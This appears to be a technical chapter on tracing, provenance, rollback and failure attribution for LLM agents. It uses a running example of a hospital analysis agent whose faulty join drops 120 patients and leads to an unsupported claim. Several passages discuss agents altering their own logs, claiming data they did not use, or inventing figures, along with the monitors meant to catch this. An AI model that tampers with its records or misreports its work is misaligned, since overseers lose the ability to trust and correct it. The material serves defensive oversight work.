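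OpenTelemetry's conventions were most likely still unfinished in late August, judging by the project's own label and Wang's dated account of the repository. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), an engineer's article of 8 October, also calls them unstable, though it is a weaker source. Business Tech Navigator, by contrast, describes a "release" that standardizes how model requests, planning loops and tool calls appear in traces, but OpenTelemetry's label and Wang's account are better evidence.

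The status matters because the names keep changing. According to Greptime, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI, and version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry has older instrumentation keep producing the old names unless the user switches to the new ones. Two harnesses can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same thing. As Fngi points out, a dashboard that filters on one name will silently miss data recorded under the other.

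Keeping tracing up to date across agent frameworks takes a lot of work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that engineers have to find where to attach tracing in each framework, match the framework's operations to the GenAI semantic conventions, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this. The agents propose a plan and write the code, a program called Weaver checks the output, and engineers review both the plan and the finished code.

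### Choosing where and what to log

Developers who follow a naming scheme must still decide which operations to record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares logging systems by where they observe an agent, what they record and how they capture it.

A system can observe single calls to models and tools, link those calls into one run, or follow what passes between agents and outside services. The studies generally cover activity within one agent well but cover exchanges between agents less consistently. A record of an exchange must show who sent what to whom, as well as what happened at each end.

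Suppose that in the hospital study one agent prepares the patient table and another compares the predictors. Even if each agent keeps a complete log of its own work, a reader can't tell whether the comparison used the full table or the one missing 120 patients if neither log identifies the file that the first agent passed to the second. Seyedghorban and colleagues therefore record the sender, the receiver and a message identifier whenever one agent writes to another.

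Most systems record some mix of inputs, results, times, costs and the agent's state. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or permissions. Wang, Sun and colleagues explain that a harness can observe a call and its result directly, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning and permissions.

An agent's stated reasoning can be useful. If the agent wrote before the join that it expected every patient to match, a reader could compare that expectation with the result. But the model's account of why it acted may be incomplete or inaccurate. Some logs contain no reasoning, and a tool called Watson is designed to reconstruct it from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues rightly treat these reconstructions as inferences, since they are not the agent's own words.

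Permission records show what an agent was allowed to do and, when one agent acts for another, who delegated the authority. Without them, a trace can show that an agent deleted a table but not whether anyone had allowed it to. They wouldn't help with the join, because it didn't violate any permissions.

### Inside the harness or at its edges

Most of the logging systems in the survey capture events from inside the agent's own software. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) is a typical example. Its Python package replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper that logs the start of the call, runs the original method, and then logs the result and duration. If the method raises an error, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on.

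AgentTrace divides what it records into three "surfaces":

- The operational surface contains the agent's method calls, with summaries of their arguments and results.
- The cognitive surface contains prompts, answers and any reasoning that the model writes between recognizable markers.
- The contextual surface contains dealings with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries, including how many rows a query returned.

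Every AgentTrace record carries a trace identifier, a span identifier and a timestamp, so a reader can link a database query to the method that made it and the reasoning that preceded it. By default, AgentTrace writes operational and cognitive records to a local file but sends contextual records mainly to an OpenTelemetry system, so someone who has only the local file may not have the database queries.

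The wrapper would log step 9 as a normal completion because the join raised no error. The log would include the row count of 880 if the summary of the result gave the number of rows, but a summary that gave only the result's type would show only that the join had returned a table.

When a model's output contains a marked reasoning section, the package's wrapper logs that section and returns the answer without it. If the harness would normally include the reasoning in the next prompt, the agent may behave differently when logging is on. This makes it doubtful that the package is non-intrusive, as AlSayyad and colleagues describe it.

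By design, a logging failure in the package never stops the agent. This is sensible for a customer service agent, which should keep working when its log storage is down, but more questionable for research. If nobody will accept a result without a trace, it might be better to stop the run than to let it continue for hours without one.

The alternative is to intercept the agent's actions at a boundary outside its own software. AgentSight, a system in the survey, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. It monitors exchanges with the model at the library that encrypts network traffic, and effects on the system at the kernel. Mishra and colleagues, also in the survey, instead place a gateway between agents and outside tools and record the calls that pass through it.

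| | Inside the harness | At a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees well | Which agent and step an operation belongs to, and any stated reasoning | Commands, file access and traffic, including those of programs that nobody instrumented |
| Misses | Activity outside the instrumented software | Why an action happened, and often which step it belongs to |
| Stops working when | The framework changes | Activity takes a route that the interceptor doesn't cover |
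| Could record at step 9 | The code of the join and its printed output, if content recording is on | The reading of both tables, and any file the code wrote |

Neither method would capture the 880 rows if they existed only in the program's memory. For oversight, boundary interception has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the agent's software to report its own activity. This matters because an agent that can write to the folder holding its log could alter that log.

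Combining records from inside and outside the agent should give a fuller account, but each outside event has to be matched to the step that caused it. For instance, three agents may read the same file within a second, and the operating system does not track which plan each was following. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that only a few systems combine both kinds of record. They recommend giving each run a stable identifier that appears in both.

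When an agent runs on a provider's servers, customers often can't use either method, so they depend on the records the provider releases. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October. Customers can send traces from its managed agents and other services to the observability tools they already use.

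### Privacy, storage and sampling

Recording everything would avoid having to predict which details will matter, but it has drawbacks, the most serious of which is the risk to privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data. An older version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any instrumentation that captures prompts and answers to let users turn this off, partly because end users may not want their information sent to another system. In the hospital study, full message recording could copy patients' laboratory results into a trace store that more people can read than the original database.

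An interceptor at the network boundary raises the same problem. It can collect the text of messages even when content recording in the harness is off, so turning off recording in only one of the two places does not protect the data.

The counts 1,000, 1,000 and 880 would reveal the error, take up little space and identify no patient. A list of the 120 unmatched patient numbers would explain the error more quickly, because the missing zeros would be obvious, but that list is personal data. An engineer might record the counts for every run and keep the list in the hospital's own system.

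Recording full text also takes up a lot of space, because the same messages can be stored many times. OpenTelemetry's attribute for input messages holds the chat history that the model received, and Bolin's account of Codex shows that a harness may resend the whole conversation with every call. Suppose the first call's input is 2,000 tokens, each later input is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, and the harness never compacts the conversation. By step 40 there are 80,000 tokens of distinct text, but the 40 spans together contain 1.64 million tokens, about 20 times as much.

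Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier saves space. So does truncating the text, which OpenTelemetry allows. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can store a short preview of a message with its hash, a fixed-length code computed from the full text. Two messages with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a reader can check whether the message one agent received is the one another agent sent. But a reader can't recover the full text from the hash, and a preview of a long output may end before the line containing "880 rows".

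Logging may also slow the agent down. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that AgentTrace adds little overhead because it typically writes only two events per call and exports them in batches while the agent continues, but they don't report any timings. The delay is probably small compared with a model call that takes several seconds, but that is a guess without measurements.

Operators of busy systems save storage by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. If they decide whether to keep a trace at the start of the run, they have little information. The attributes that OpenTelemetry lists as important for the decision are the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of these can show that a join will go wrong at step 9. An operator who randomly kept 10% of runs would have a 90% chance of discarding the run with that error.

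Deciding after the run allows better rules, but requires holding all the spans until the run ends. A common choice is to keep every run that had an error or was unusually slow, plus a small share of the rest. That rule suits web services but not the hospital run, which would count as an ordinary success. When a run supports a published claim, there is a good case for keeping its whole trace, since people may not question the result until months later.

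### Planting faults to test a trace

A direct way to test whether a trace is good enough would be to cause a known fault and see whether a reader can find it. Seyedghorban and colleagues built llmmas-otel, which can do the first part. It wraps an existing group of agents, records their work as spans and can introduce a fault at a chosen point. A user can then run the same task with and without the fault and compare the two traces.

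The fault-injection tool can delay, drop or truncate a message between agents. It can make one of an agent's tools appear to be missing, make a tool or model call time out, or return a malformed response. It can also simulate a network failure or a provider's refusal to accept more requests. The affected span keeps its usual type and receives extra attributes that identify the injected fault.

The published experiment used only delays. The researchers ran 30 programming tasks five times each under three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay to the first model call in the planning phase, and a one-second delay to the message that passed the plan to the coding agent. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay and called the result amplification. A value of 1 means a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

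| System | Place of the delay | Mean amplification | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Message between agents | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev, a larger group of software agents | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev, a larger group of software agents | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues take the ChatDev figures as evidence that a small disturbance spreads through many later interactions. This is possible, but it's hard to see why a one-second pause that changes no text would add almost a minute of work. Agents often take different paths on the same task, as the paper notes, and this alone makes some runs much longer than others. The large gaps between the means and medians suggest that a few very long runs strongly influence the means. The paper doesn't report how much running times varied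 without a fault, so readers can't separate the effect of the delay from ordinary variation.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a trace would expose an error like the one at step 9. A delay appears in the timestamps of any trace, and here the span also carries a label marking the fault as planted by the tool. None of the available faults is a well-formed but wrong result. The closest is a shortened message, which the researchers didn't test. The main attributes they list for a tool call describe the tool and its arguments but not its output, so a wrong table might leave no sign in the span for the call that produced it.

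The researchers could use the same approach for a better test. The tool could silently remove 12% of the rows from a table and hide the label. People or programs that hadn't seen the fault would have to find it from the trace, and the researchers could repeat the test with different kinds of record left out.

### When a detailed record is still not enough

Wang, Sun and colleagues propose a similar approach, arguing that the size of a trace is a poor guide to its value because different questions need different evidence, and later analysis can't faithfully recover what the log omitted. Researchers could withhold one type of record at a time and see which analyses stop working, which would help them identify the smallest set of records sufficient for each purpose. So far this is only a proposal, and the survey, which compares published designs, doesn't measure how often real logs are inadequate.

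The step 9 span illustrates the argument. An operator could use timings alone to find out why a run was slow, but would need row counts to tell whether the join lost patients. To tell whether it lost a particular kind of patient, the operator would need a link from the joined table back to the original data. Even a trace with thousands of messages might lack both the row counts and the link.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also warn that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. Several of the systems they reviewed convert traces from different agents into a shared format, usually with rules written for each source. One of them, FOAP, uses a language model for the conversion and keeps the original events alongside the converted ones. In FOAP's own evaluation, conversion succeeded less often as events became more varied. Even a successful conversion may give two different things the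 same name.

Token counts are a simple example. In OpenTelemetry, the input token count should include tokens that the provider served from a cache. Some providers report this total, but for others the instrumentation has to add several figures together. If a prompt has 100,000 tokens and 90,000 of them come from the cache, instrumentation that skips the addition may record 10,000 instead of 100,000. The agent will then look ten times cheaper to run than an identical one whose tokens were counted correctly.

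Harnesses can also define success differently. If the code run by a tool call ends with an error, one harness may mark the call as failed, while another may mark it as successful because the tool returned some text, even though the text was an error message. Both would produce valid `execute_tool` spans, but comparing the two agents' failure rates would be meaningless.

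## Tracing results to their sources, and restoring earlier states

In the trace of the hospital run, the join at step 9 and the code that later compares the two predictors have the same parent, the run itself. The trace records their order but not the data that passed between them. Suppose the agent saves the joined table as `merged.csv` at step 9 and saves a filtered version under the same name at step 22. The trace would look the same whether a script at step 30 read the new file or used the old table still in the program's memory.

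*AgentTrails* (2026) describes a tool that tries to make results easier to verify by using the trace to rebuild a graph of which results fed into which. In its example, a physics calculation, the trace held the tool calls and their numerical results, but the calculation was hard to verify from their order alone. Such a graph records each result's provenance, or where it came from. It can be rebuilt afterwards only if the trace kept enough information to identify each input.

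### The W3C PROV model

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that defines entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so in PROV the word covers people, organisations and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

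Seven core relations connect them. Usage links an activity to an entity it used, and generation links an entity to the activity that produced it. Derivation links an entity to an earlier one that influenced it. Communication links two activities when one used something the other produced. The other three concern responsibility. Attribution links an entity to an agent, association links an activity to an agent, and delegation links an agent to the agent it acted for.

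For the table behind the hospital agent's conclusion, the graph might contain these links, with invented step numbers after the join:

```
comparison table            wasGeneratedBy     compare accuracy (step 35)
compare accuracy (step 35)  used               predictions
predictions                 wasGeneratedBy     apply predictors (step 20)
apply predictors (step 20)  used               established and new predictors
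apply predictors (step 20)  used               cleaned table, 880 rows
cleaned table, 880 rows     wasGeneratedBy     clean data (step 12)
clean data (step 12)        used               joined table, 880 rows
joined table, 880 rows      wasGeneratedBy     join (step 9)
join (step 9)               used               join script
join (step 9)               used               laboratory table, 1,000 rows
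join (step 9)               used               response table, 1,000 rows
each activity above         wasAssociatedWith  research agent
research agent              actedOnBehalfOf    hospital analyst
```

Someone who doubts the comparison can follow the links back through four activities instead of reading 40 steps. The row counts show where 120 patients disappeared from the data. PROV doesn't require row counts, so an engineer has to attach them. Without them, the graph would have the same shape and look just as sound. Someone who knows that the join is faulty can also follow the links forward to every table and chart that depends on it.

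Recording derivation takes more care than recording usage and generation. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Likewise, an agent's script can open five files and produce output that depends on only two of them. A recorder that treats every opened file as a source will add false links to the graph, and PROV doesn't specify how to determine which links are real.

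### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls as types of activity, and prompts and responses as types of entity. To collect the data, a programmer marks each tool function so that the system records its inputs and outputs, and sends model calls through a wrapper that records the prompt, the response and the model's settings. In the hospital run, the graph could then link the join to the model response that contained its code, and that response to its prompt.

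The researchers tried this on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer under AI control, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next. The paper works through five queries, including one that finds the prompt behind a surprising decision and one that finds the later decisions it affected. These examples show what people can learn from the graph, but the paper doesn't measure how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the workflow. Someone must also identify a faulty decision before they can use the query that finds the origin of bad data.

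*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that maps agents' records onto PROV, points out that PROV can't directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because this depends on the content of both. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as an item in the record and linking it to its evidence. For the hospital agent, this would link the sentence "4 points better" to the comparison table, but someone would still have to judge whether a table of 880 patients supports a statement about 1,000.

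The other gap is that scientific workflow software records what ran but rarely why a person chose one configuration over another, according to *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026). A graph can contain the code that dropped unmatched patients without showing whether the agent meant to drop them.

### Hashes, versions, environments and append-only logs

A provenance graph is useful only if "joined table" refers to one particular set of contents. File names don't guarantee this, as `merged.csv` shows, so many systems identify a file by a hash of its contents, which changes if even one character changes.

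In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in a research assistant made by their company. The application logs each of the agent's tool calls, recording the tool's inputs, the model in use, the files the call read or wrote, and each file's hash. If the agent's notebook cites a chart and the agent later redraws the chart, the application marks the citation as stale. In the hospital study, the mark would warn a reader that the text still described the chart made before someone repaired the join.

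The application also labels how it knows that a step touched a file. It calls a link "observed" if the tool named the file or the file changed while a command ran, "inferred" if a neighbouring step might have made the change, and "declared" if only the model asserted it. These labels matter because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, the data an agent claims to have used may not be the data it used. But comparing a folder before and after a script runs shows which files the script wrote, not which ones it read. The hospital agent's script also took its data from a database, so the `used` links at the join would have to come from another source, such as the spans of the two queries.

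If the agent overwrites `merged.csv`, the old hash can be used to show that the contents changed, but recovering them requires a stored copy. Version control provides such copies for code. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026), the pipeline saves each new analysis tool as a single change, so a person can remove a faulty tool in one operation. Data also need stored copies. For a live database, this means saving the result of a query, because the same query may return different patients next month.

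The same code may not run again, even on the same data, without the same software. In a study cited by Brueckner and colleagues, Samuel and Mietchen were able to install the listed software for 10,388 published biomedical notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. Only 1,203 of these notebooks ran without error, and 879 (8.5%) reproduced the original result. Missing libraries were the most common cause of failure. A fixed environment, such as a container image with exact versions of every library, would prevent many of these failures. The log in K-Dense BYOK doesn't yet record library versions, the Python version or random seeds, which its developers acknowledge is the largest gap in their system.

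An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Its protection depends on who can write to the storage. In K-Dense BYOK, the agent has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is a text file in the project folder. The agent can run commands with the user's permissions, so it could probably alter the file that way.

A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who can rewrite all the later entries can still hide an edit, unless another person has a copy of the latest hash. The paper's title describes the notebook as "hash-chained", but its description of the log mentions only appended lines and file hashes.

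| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is the same as when the system computed the hash | Whether the contents were right to begin with |
| Versioned code and data | Which script and which table a step used, if the step recorded their versions | Whether the script does what the study needs |
| Fixed environment | Which software the code ran with | Whether random choices or outside services will behave the same way again |
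| Append-only log on protected storage | Nobody has changed or removed earlier entries | Whether the entries were true and complete when written |

None of these would have stopped the faulty join, because the 880-row table would still have had a valid hash, a versioned script and a permanent log entry.

Zhou's astrophysics pipeline goes further by enforcing provenance. A program rejects an agent's report unless every number in it appears in the original request, appears in the recorded output of an approved tool, or is cited to a specific place in a published paper. The rule prevents an agent from inventing a figure, but Zhou acknowledges that it doesn't establish that the figure is correct. It also doesn't check that the number came from the right place in the output. The hospital agent's report would pass if the comparison tool had printed the 4 points, since the figure of 1,000 patients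 was in the request.

A bug in Zhou's own toolkit closely resembles the case of the lost patients. Code written by a human dropped all the data from one of an X-ray telescope's three detectors, and a person noticed the bug. Any number computed with that code could still have had a complete record of its origin.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Once someone has traced an error to its source, they have to roll the run back to a point before the error began. Rollback means restoring a checkpoint, a saved state of the run, and continuing from there.

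Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint after every fifth step of the hospital run, and someone discovers the faulty join after step 40. The checkpoints from steps 10 to 40 all contain the 880-row table or results based on it, so the agent has to return to the step 5 checkpoint and redo 35 steps. If someone had discovered the error after step 10, the agent would have had to redo only 5.

With a checkpoint every k steps and an error at step e, the last sound checkpoint is at step k × ⌊(e − 1)/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If an error at step 9 is discovered at step 40, saving after every step instead of every five moves the last sound checkpoint from step 5 to step 8 and reduces the work to redo from 35 steps to 32. Finding the error at step 10 instead of step 40 saves 30 steps. More frequent checkpoints are therefore a poor substitute for earlier detection, at least when steps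 take about the same amount of work.

The graph may let the system keep some of the later work. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes using the links between results during the run to decide which results a change has made invalid. If steps 14 to 18 of the hospital run had only collected background papers, the system could keep them. But an agent usually reads the whole conversation before each action. If it had read "880 patients" at step 10, that number might have influenced which papers it looked for, even though no file connects the two.

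A checkpoint also has to cover more than the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which a harness can always roll back by cutting the context to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Restoring one without the other can cause new errors. If the harness cuts the conversation back to step 5 but leaves the folder unchanged, the agent may find `merged.csv` and assume it is a sound input. Variables in a running program's memory can cause the same problem.

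A restored agent may also repeat its mistake, so the operator should add the missing rule, for example that every patient must have a match. Checkpoints have uses besides repair. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), people who audit finished research receive them with the paper and code.

### Replaying a run and running it again

An agent run again from the same starting point may behave differently. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* lists three sources of variation: sampling, model updates and interactions with tools. A model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually samples one at random. A different choice early on can lead to different code, results and next steps. Always choosing the most probable text removes this randomness, but the provider may still have updated the model, and a web search may return new pages.

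In Zhou, a pipeline received the same request three times, with the same models, starting tools and telescope data. One run wrote no new tools and recovered 8 of the 14 published measurements. The other two wrote six and seven tools and recovered all 14. The shortest run took 3.5 hours and the longest 21.5. Three runs aren't enough to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they show that repeating a run may not reveal what happened the first time.

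Replay avoids the problem by using recorded outputs. The harness stores every model response and tool result in order, then supplies them during the replay instead of calling the model or tools again. An engineer can stop at step 9 and see what the agent had read, or run a new monitor over the old run to see whether it would have raised an alarm.

When an engineer changes something the agent would have read, the outputs recorded after that point no longer apply. For example, if a repaired join returns 1,000 rows, the stored response at step 10 was generated from a different prompt. The engineer can replay steps 1 to 8 from the record but has to run a live model from step 9, and its outputs can vary between runs.

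Re-running the agent's code on the saved data is a separate test. In the hospital study, this would reproduce the 4-point lead and confirm that the figure came from that code and those 880 patients. Running the whole agent again from the start tests whether the conclusion depends on the path one run happened to take. But agreement between runs is misleading if they all make the same mistake.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

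A replay must not repeat the original actions. If an agent emailed a collaborator at step 30 and the harness restores step 25, the email is still in the collaborator's inbox, but the agent's context no longer mentions it, so the agent may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, warns that restarts can duplicate irreversible actions. One precaution is to keep a list of such actions outside the checkpoint. *Can You Undo It?* reports that a system called ACRFence does this and uses the list to limit what a restored agent may retry.

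Some researchers have borrowed a more general solution from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that the system either accepts (commits) or abandons as a whole. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to an agent's steps, which commit only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system reverses their effects or compensates for them.

A compensating action counteracts an earlier one, as cancelling a booking does. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions an agent has taken, and a separate undo agent can reverse them. Reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. Compensation may be incomplete, because a cancellation can carry a fee and a collaborator may read a message before the correction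 arrives.

The alternative is to delay an action until the system is ready to commit. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine delay with compensation, depending on the type of effect:

| Type of effect | Examples | When it happens | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, refundable bookings | At once | Atomix compensates, in reverse order |
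| Bufferable | Changes to local files or memory | At commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Emails, money transfers, physical actions | At commit | Atomix never carries it out |

When an agent books a trip, for instance, Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email and reports to the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and drops the email. Before committing, it waits until no earlier unfinished work can affect the same resources.

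The researchers tested recovery on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, by giving every tool call a 30% chance of failing. A task counted as a success only if the agent left no duplicate or half-finished changes. Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks (57%), while most of the other methods succeeded on 0 to 7%. But restoring checkpoints and replaying from them succeeded on 16 (53%), so this test is no reason to prefer Atomix for recovery alone.

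The difference is in irreversible actions. In a separate test, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if someone has classified the action correctly, since an email labelled as reversible would be sent immediately.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also stages an agent's effects, and uses provenance to decide whether to release them. It makes local changes in a separate copy, puts outgoing actions in an outbox, and records which results each action depends on. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for colleagues. Each call looks reasonable on its own, but the recorded dependencies show that the message derives from the secret.

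Cordon stopped prohibited effects in all 45 of the risky workflows in its evaluation, compared with 14 for adapted versions of existing defences. It also passed all 15 checks on resuming work after a rollback, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. These results come from Cordon's developers and concern the kind of failure they built it to stop, and the rollback tests covered only five sequences of actions. Rollback is still rare in the field. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, 27 offered any mechanism for it.

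A transaction can commit a wrong scientific result, so Atomix relies on the user to supply a check before the commit. Without one, it would release an email announcing the 4-point lead, because every step had finished normally. A check that all 1,000 patients were present would stop the email.

Delaying an action also fails when the agent needs its result. An agent can continue while an email waits in a queue, but it can't analyse a measurement that the laboratory hasn't made. If the next step uses up the last of a patient's blood sample, any check on the choice of sample or test has to come before that step. Afterwards, the only compensating action is to ask the patient for more blood, which can't replace a sample taken before treatment began.

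## Finding the step that caused a failure

A rollback helps only if someone knows how far back to go. In the hospital run, the trouble began with the join at step 9, well before the agent compared the predictors at step 35 and wrote the false sentence at step 40. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of finding where a failure began. Given the trace of a failed run, the task is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose error caused the failure.

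The task starts only once someone knows the run failed, so in the hospital study someone would first have to doubt the 4-point lead.

### Defining the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its formal definition. Take a failed run in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the rest of the run follow from it. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. A run can have several decisive mistakes, so the definition picks the earliest:

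```
D(i, t) = 1  if the run failed, but succeeds once step t is corrected
D(i, t) = 0  otherwise
decisive step = the smallest t for which D(i, t) = 1
```

Correcting the join at step 9 would be enough to make the hospital run succeed. If the agent should also have counted the patients when it cleaned the data at step 12, correcting that step might work too, but step 9 comes first.

Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the responsible agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact decisive step. Agent accuracy can be high while step accuracy is low because a run has few agents and many steps. If one of four agents took 20 of a run's 40 steps, identifying that agent correctly still leaves 20 steps to search. A method can also score well on agent accuracy by always naming the agent that is most often at fault. With a single agent, as in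 the hospital run, agent accuracy is always 100% and doesn't help an engineer find the decisive step.

### The Who&When study

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When from 184 failed attempts at questions that required searching the web, reading files or combining several sources. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question, and the runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team designed by people, and have 5 to 130 steps.

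Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers then gave the traces to GPT-4o, using three methods:

- Whole trace: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time, says whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
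- Binary search: the model says which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

Half of the tests also gave the model the correct answer to the original question. These are the averages over both halves, in percent:

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
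| Whole trace | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

The study's summary reports 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, but these figures come from different methods. The method that reads the whole trace scored 53.5% on agents but averaged only 8.7% on steps, worse than choosing a step at random. The best single result for steps on long runs was 8.8%, which means the correct step was found in about five runs.

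Reading step by step is weak on long runs because one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, it would reach step 20 in about 38% of runs. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice either. The accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero on runs of more than 90 steps.

The results look better if a near miss counts. On the long runs, the whole-trace method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. In those cases, an engineer could find the labeled step by reading 11 steps instead of 50.

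### What fuller traces add

The traces in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably attributed from these traces. For example, if an agent reports a wrong date, a reader can't tell whether the agent misread a correct message or accurately repeated a wrong one.

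The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, with each agent's full input, the tool logs and the system's design. Some runs come from a single software agent, and for these a method assigns blame to the agent's planning and tool-use modules instead of to separate agents. The best method that only read the traces used an agent to look up parts of them as needed. It identified the right agent or module in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the system's design, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

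Chen and colleagues report that full traces give a relative gain of 76% in finding the step that caused a failure and 22% in finding the agent responsible, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information. In percentage points, the gains are almost the same, 13 for steps and 12 for agents. Full traces help with both, but the similar absolute gains weaken the evidence that finding the step depends on them more.

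TraceElephant also reversed a result from Who&When. With the full traces, the judge model found the step that caused the failure in 28% of runs when it read everything at once and in 17% when it read step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs overwhelmed the model when it read step by step. The better way to prompt a judge model may therefore depend on the set of traces.

In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third, and 52% in the last. The low accuracy in the first third matters because errors in such systems often enter early.

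### Filtering the steps before judging them

If a long trace distracts the judge model, one remedy is to remove most of it first. DuoTrace, a filter from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, learns what successful runs look like and picks out the steps of a failed run that look unusual. It works as follows:

1. Before any failed run arrives, a language model attempts tasks from several benchmarks, and the researchers keep only the attempts that reached the right result.
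2. They train a variational autoencoder on these runs. This is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, so it rebuilds familiar material well and unfamiliar material badly.
3. A failed run comes in as a tree, in which each step hangs from the step that called it. The filter turns each step into numbers that represent the agent, the tool, the text, and how the text relates to the task and to earlier steps.
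4. The network tries to rebuild each step. The filter expresses the error as Z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that run.
5. It adds a bonus if the step looks stranger than its parent: R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z of the parent).
6. It keeps the fifth of the steps with the highest R, together with their parents and direct children, and passes these to a judge model, which names the agent and the step.

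The bonus raises the score of the step where the anomaly begins. If α is 0.5, a step with a Z of 2.0 whose parent has a Z of 0.5 gets an R of 2.75. A step with a Z of 2.2 whose parent has a Z of 2.1 gets an R of only 2.25, even though its own Z is higher.

On Who&When, the researchers combined the filter with CORRECT, an existing method that gives the judge condensed descriptions of known errors. Agent accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.3% and step accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0%. On the long runs alone, step accuracy rose from 20.7% to 31.0%, and the judging took 33 minutes instead of 81.

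The filter did much better than the judges. It ranked the labelled step in the top fifth in 91% of long runs and 98% of short ones. A short run has at most 10 steps, so its top fifth is at most two steps, and picking one at random would be right about 49% of the time. Five of the six judges that used the filter scored lower than that on short runs. Their input also included the neighbouring steps, which gave them more wrong steps to choose from.

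Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step isn't necessarily harmful. A filter of this kind might also discard a harmful step that looks normal, such as the hospital join, which was ordinary code that returned a tidy table.

### Signals inside a model

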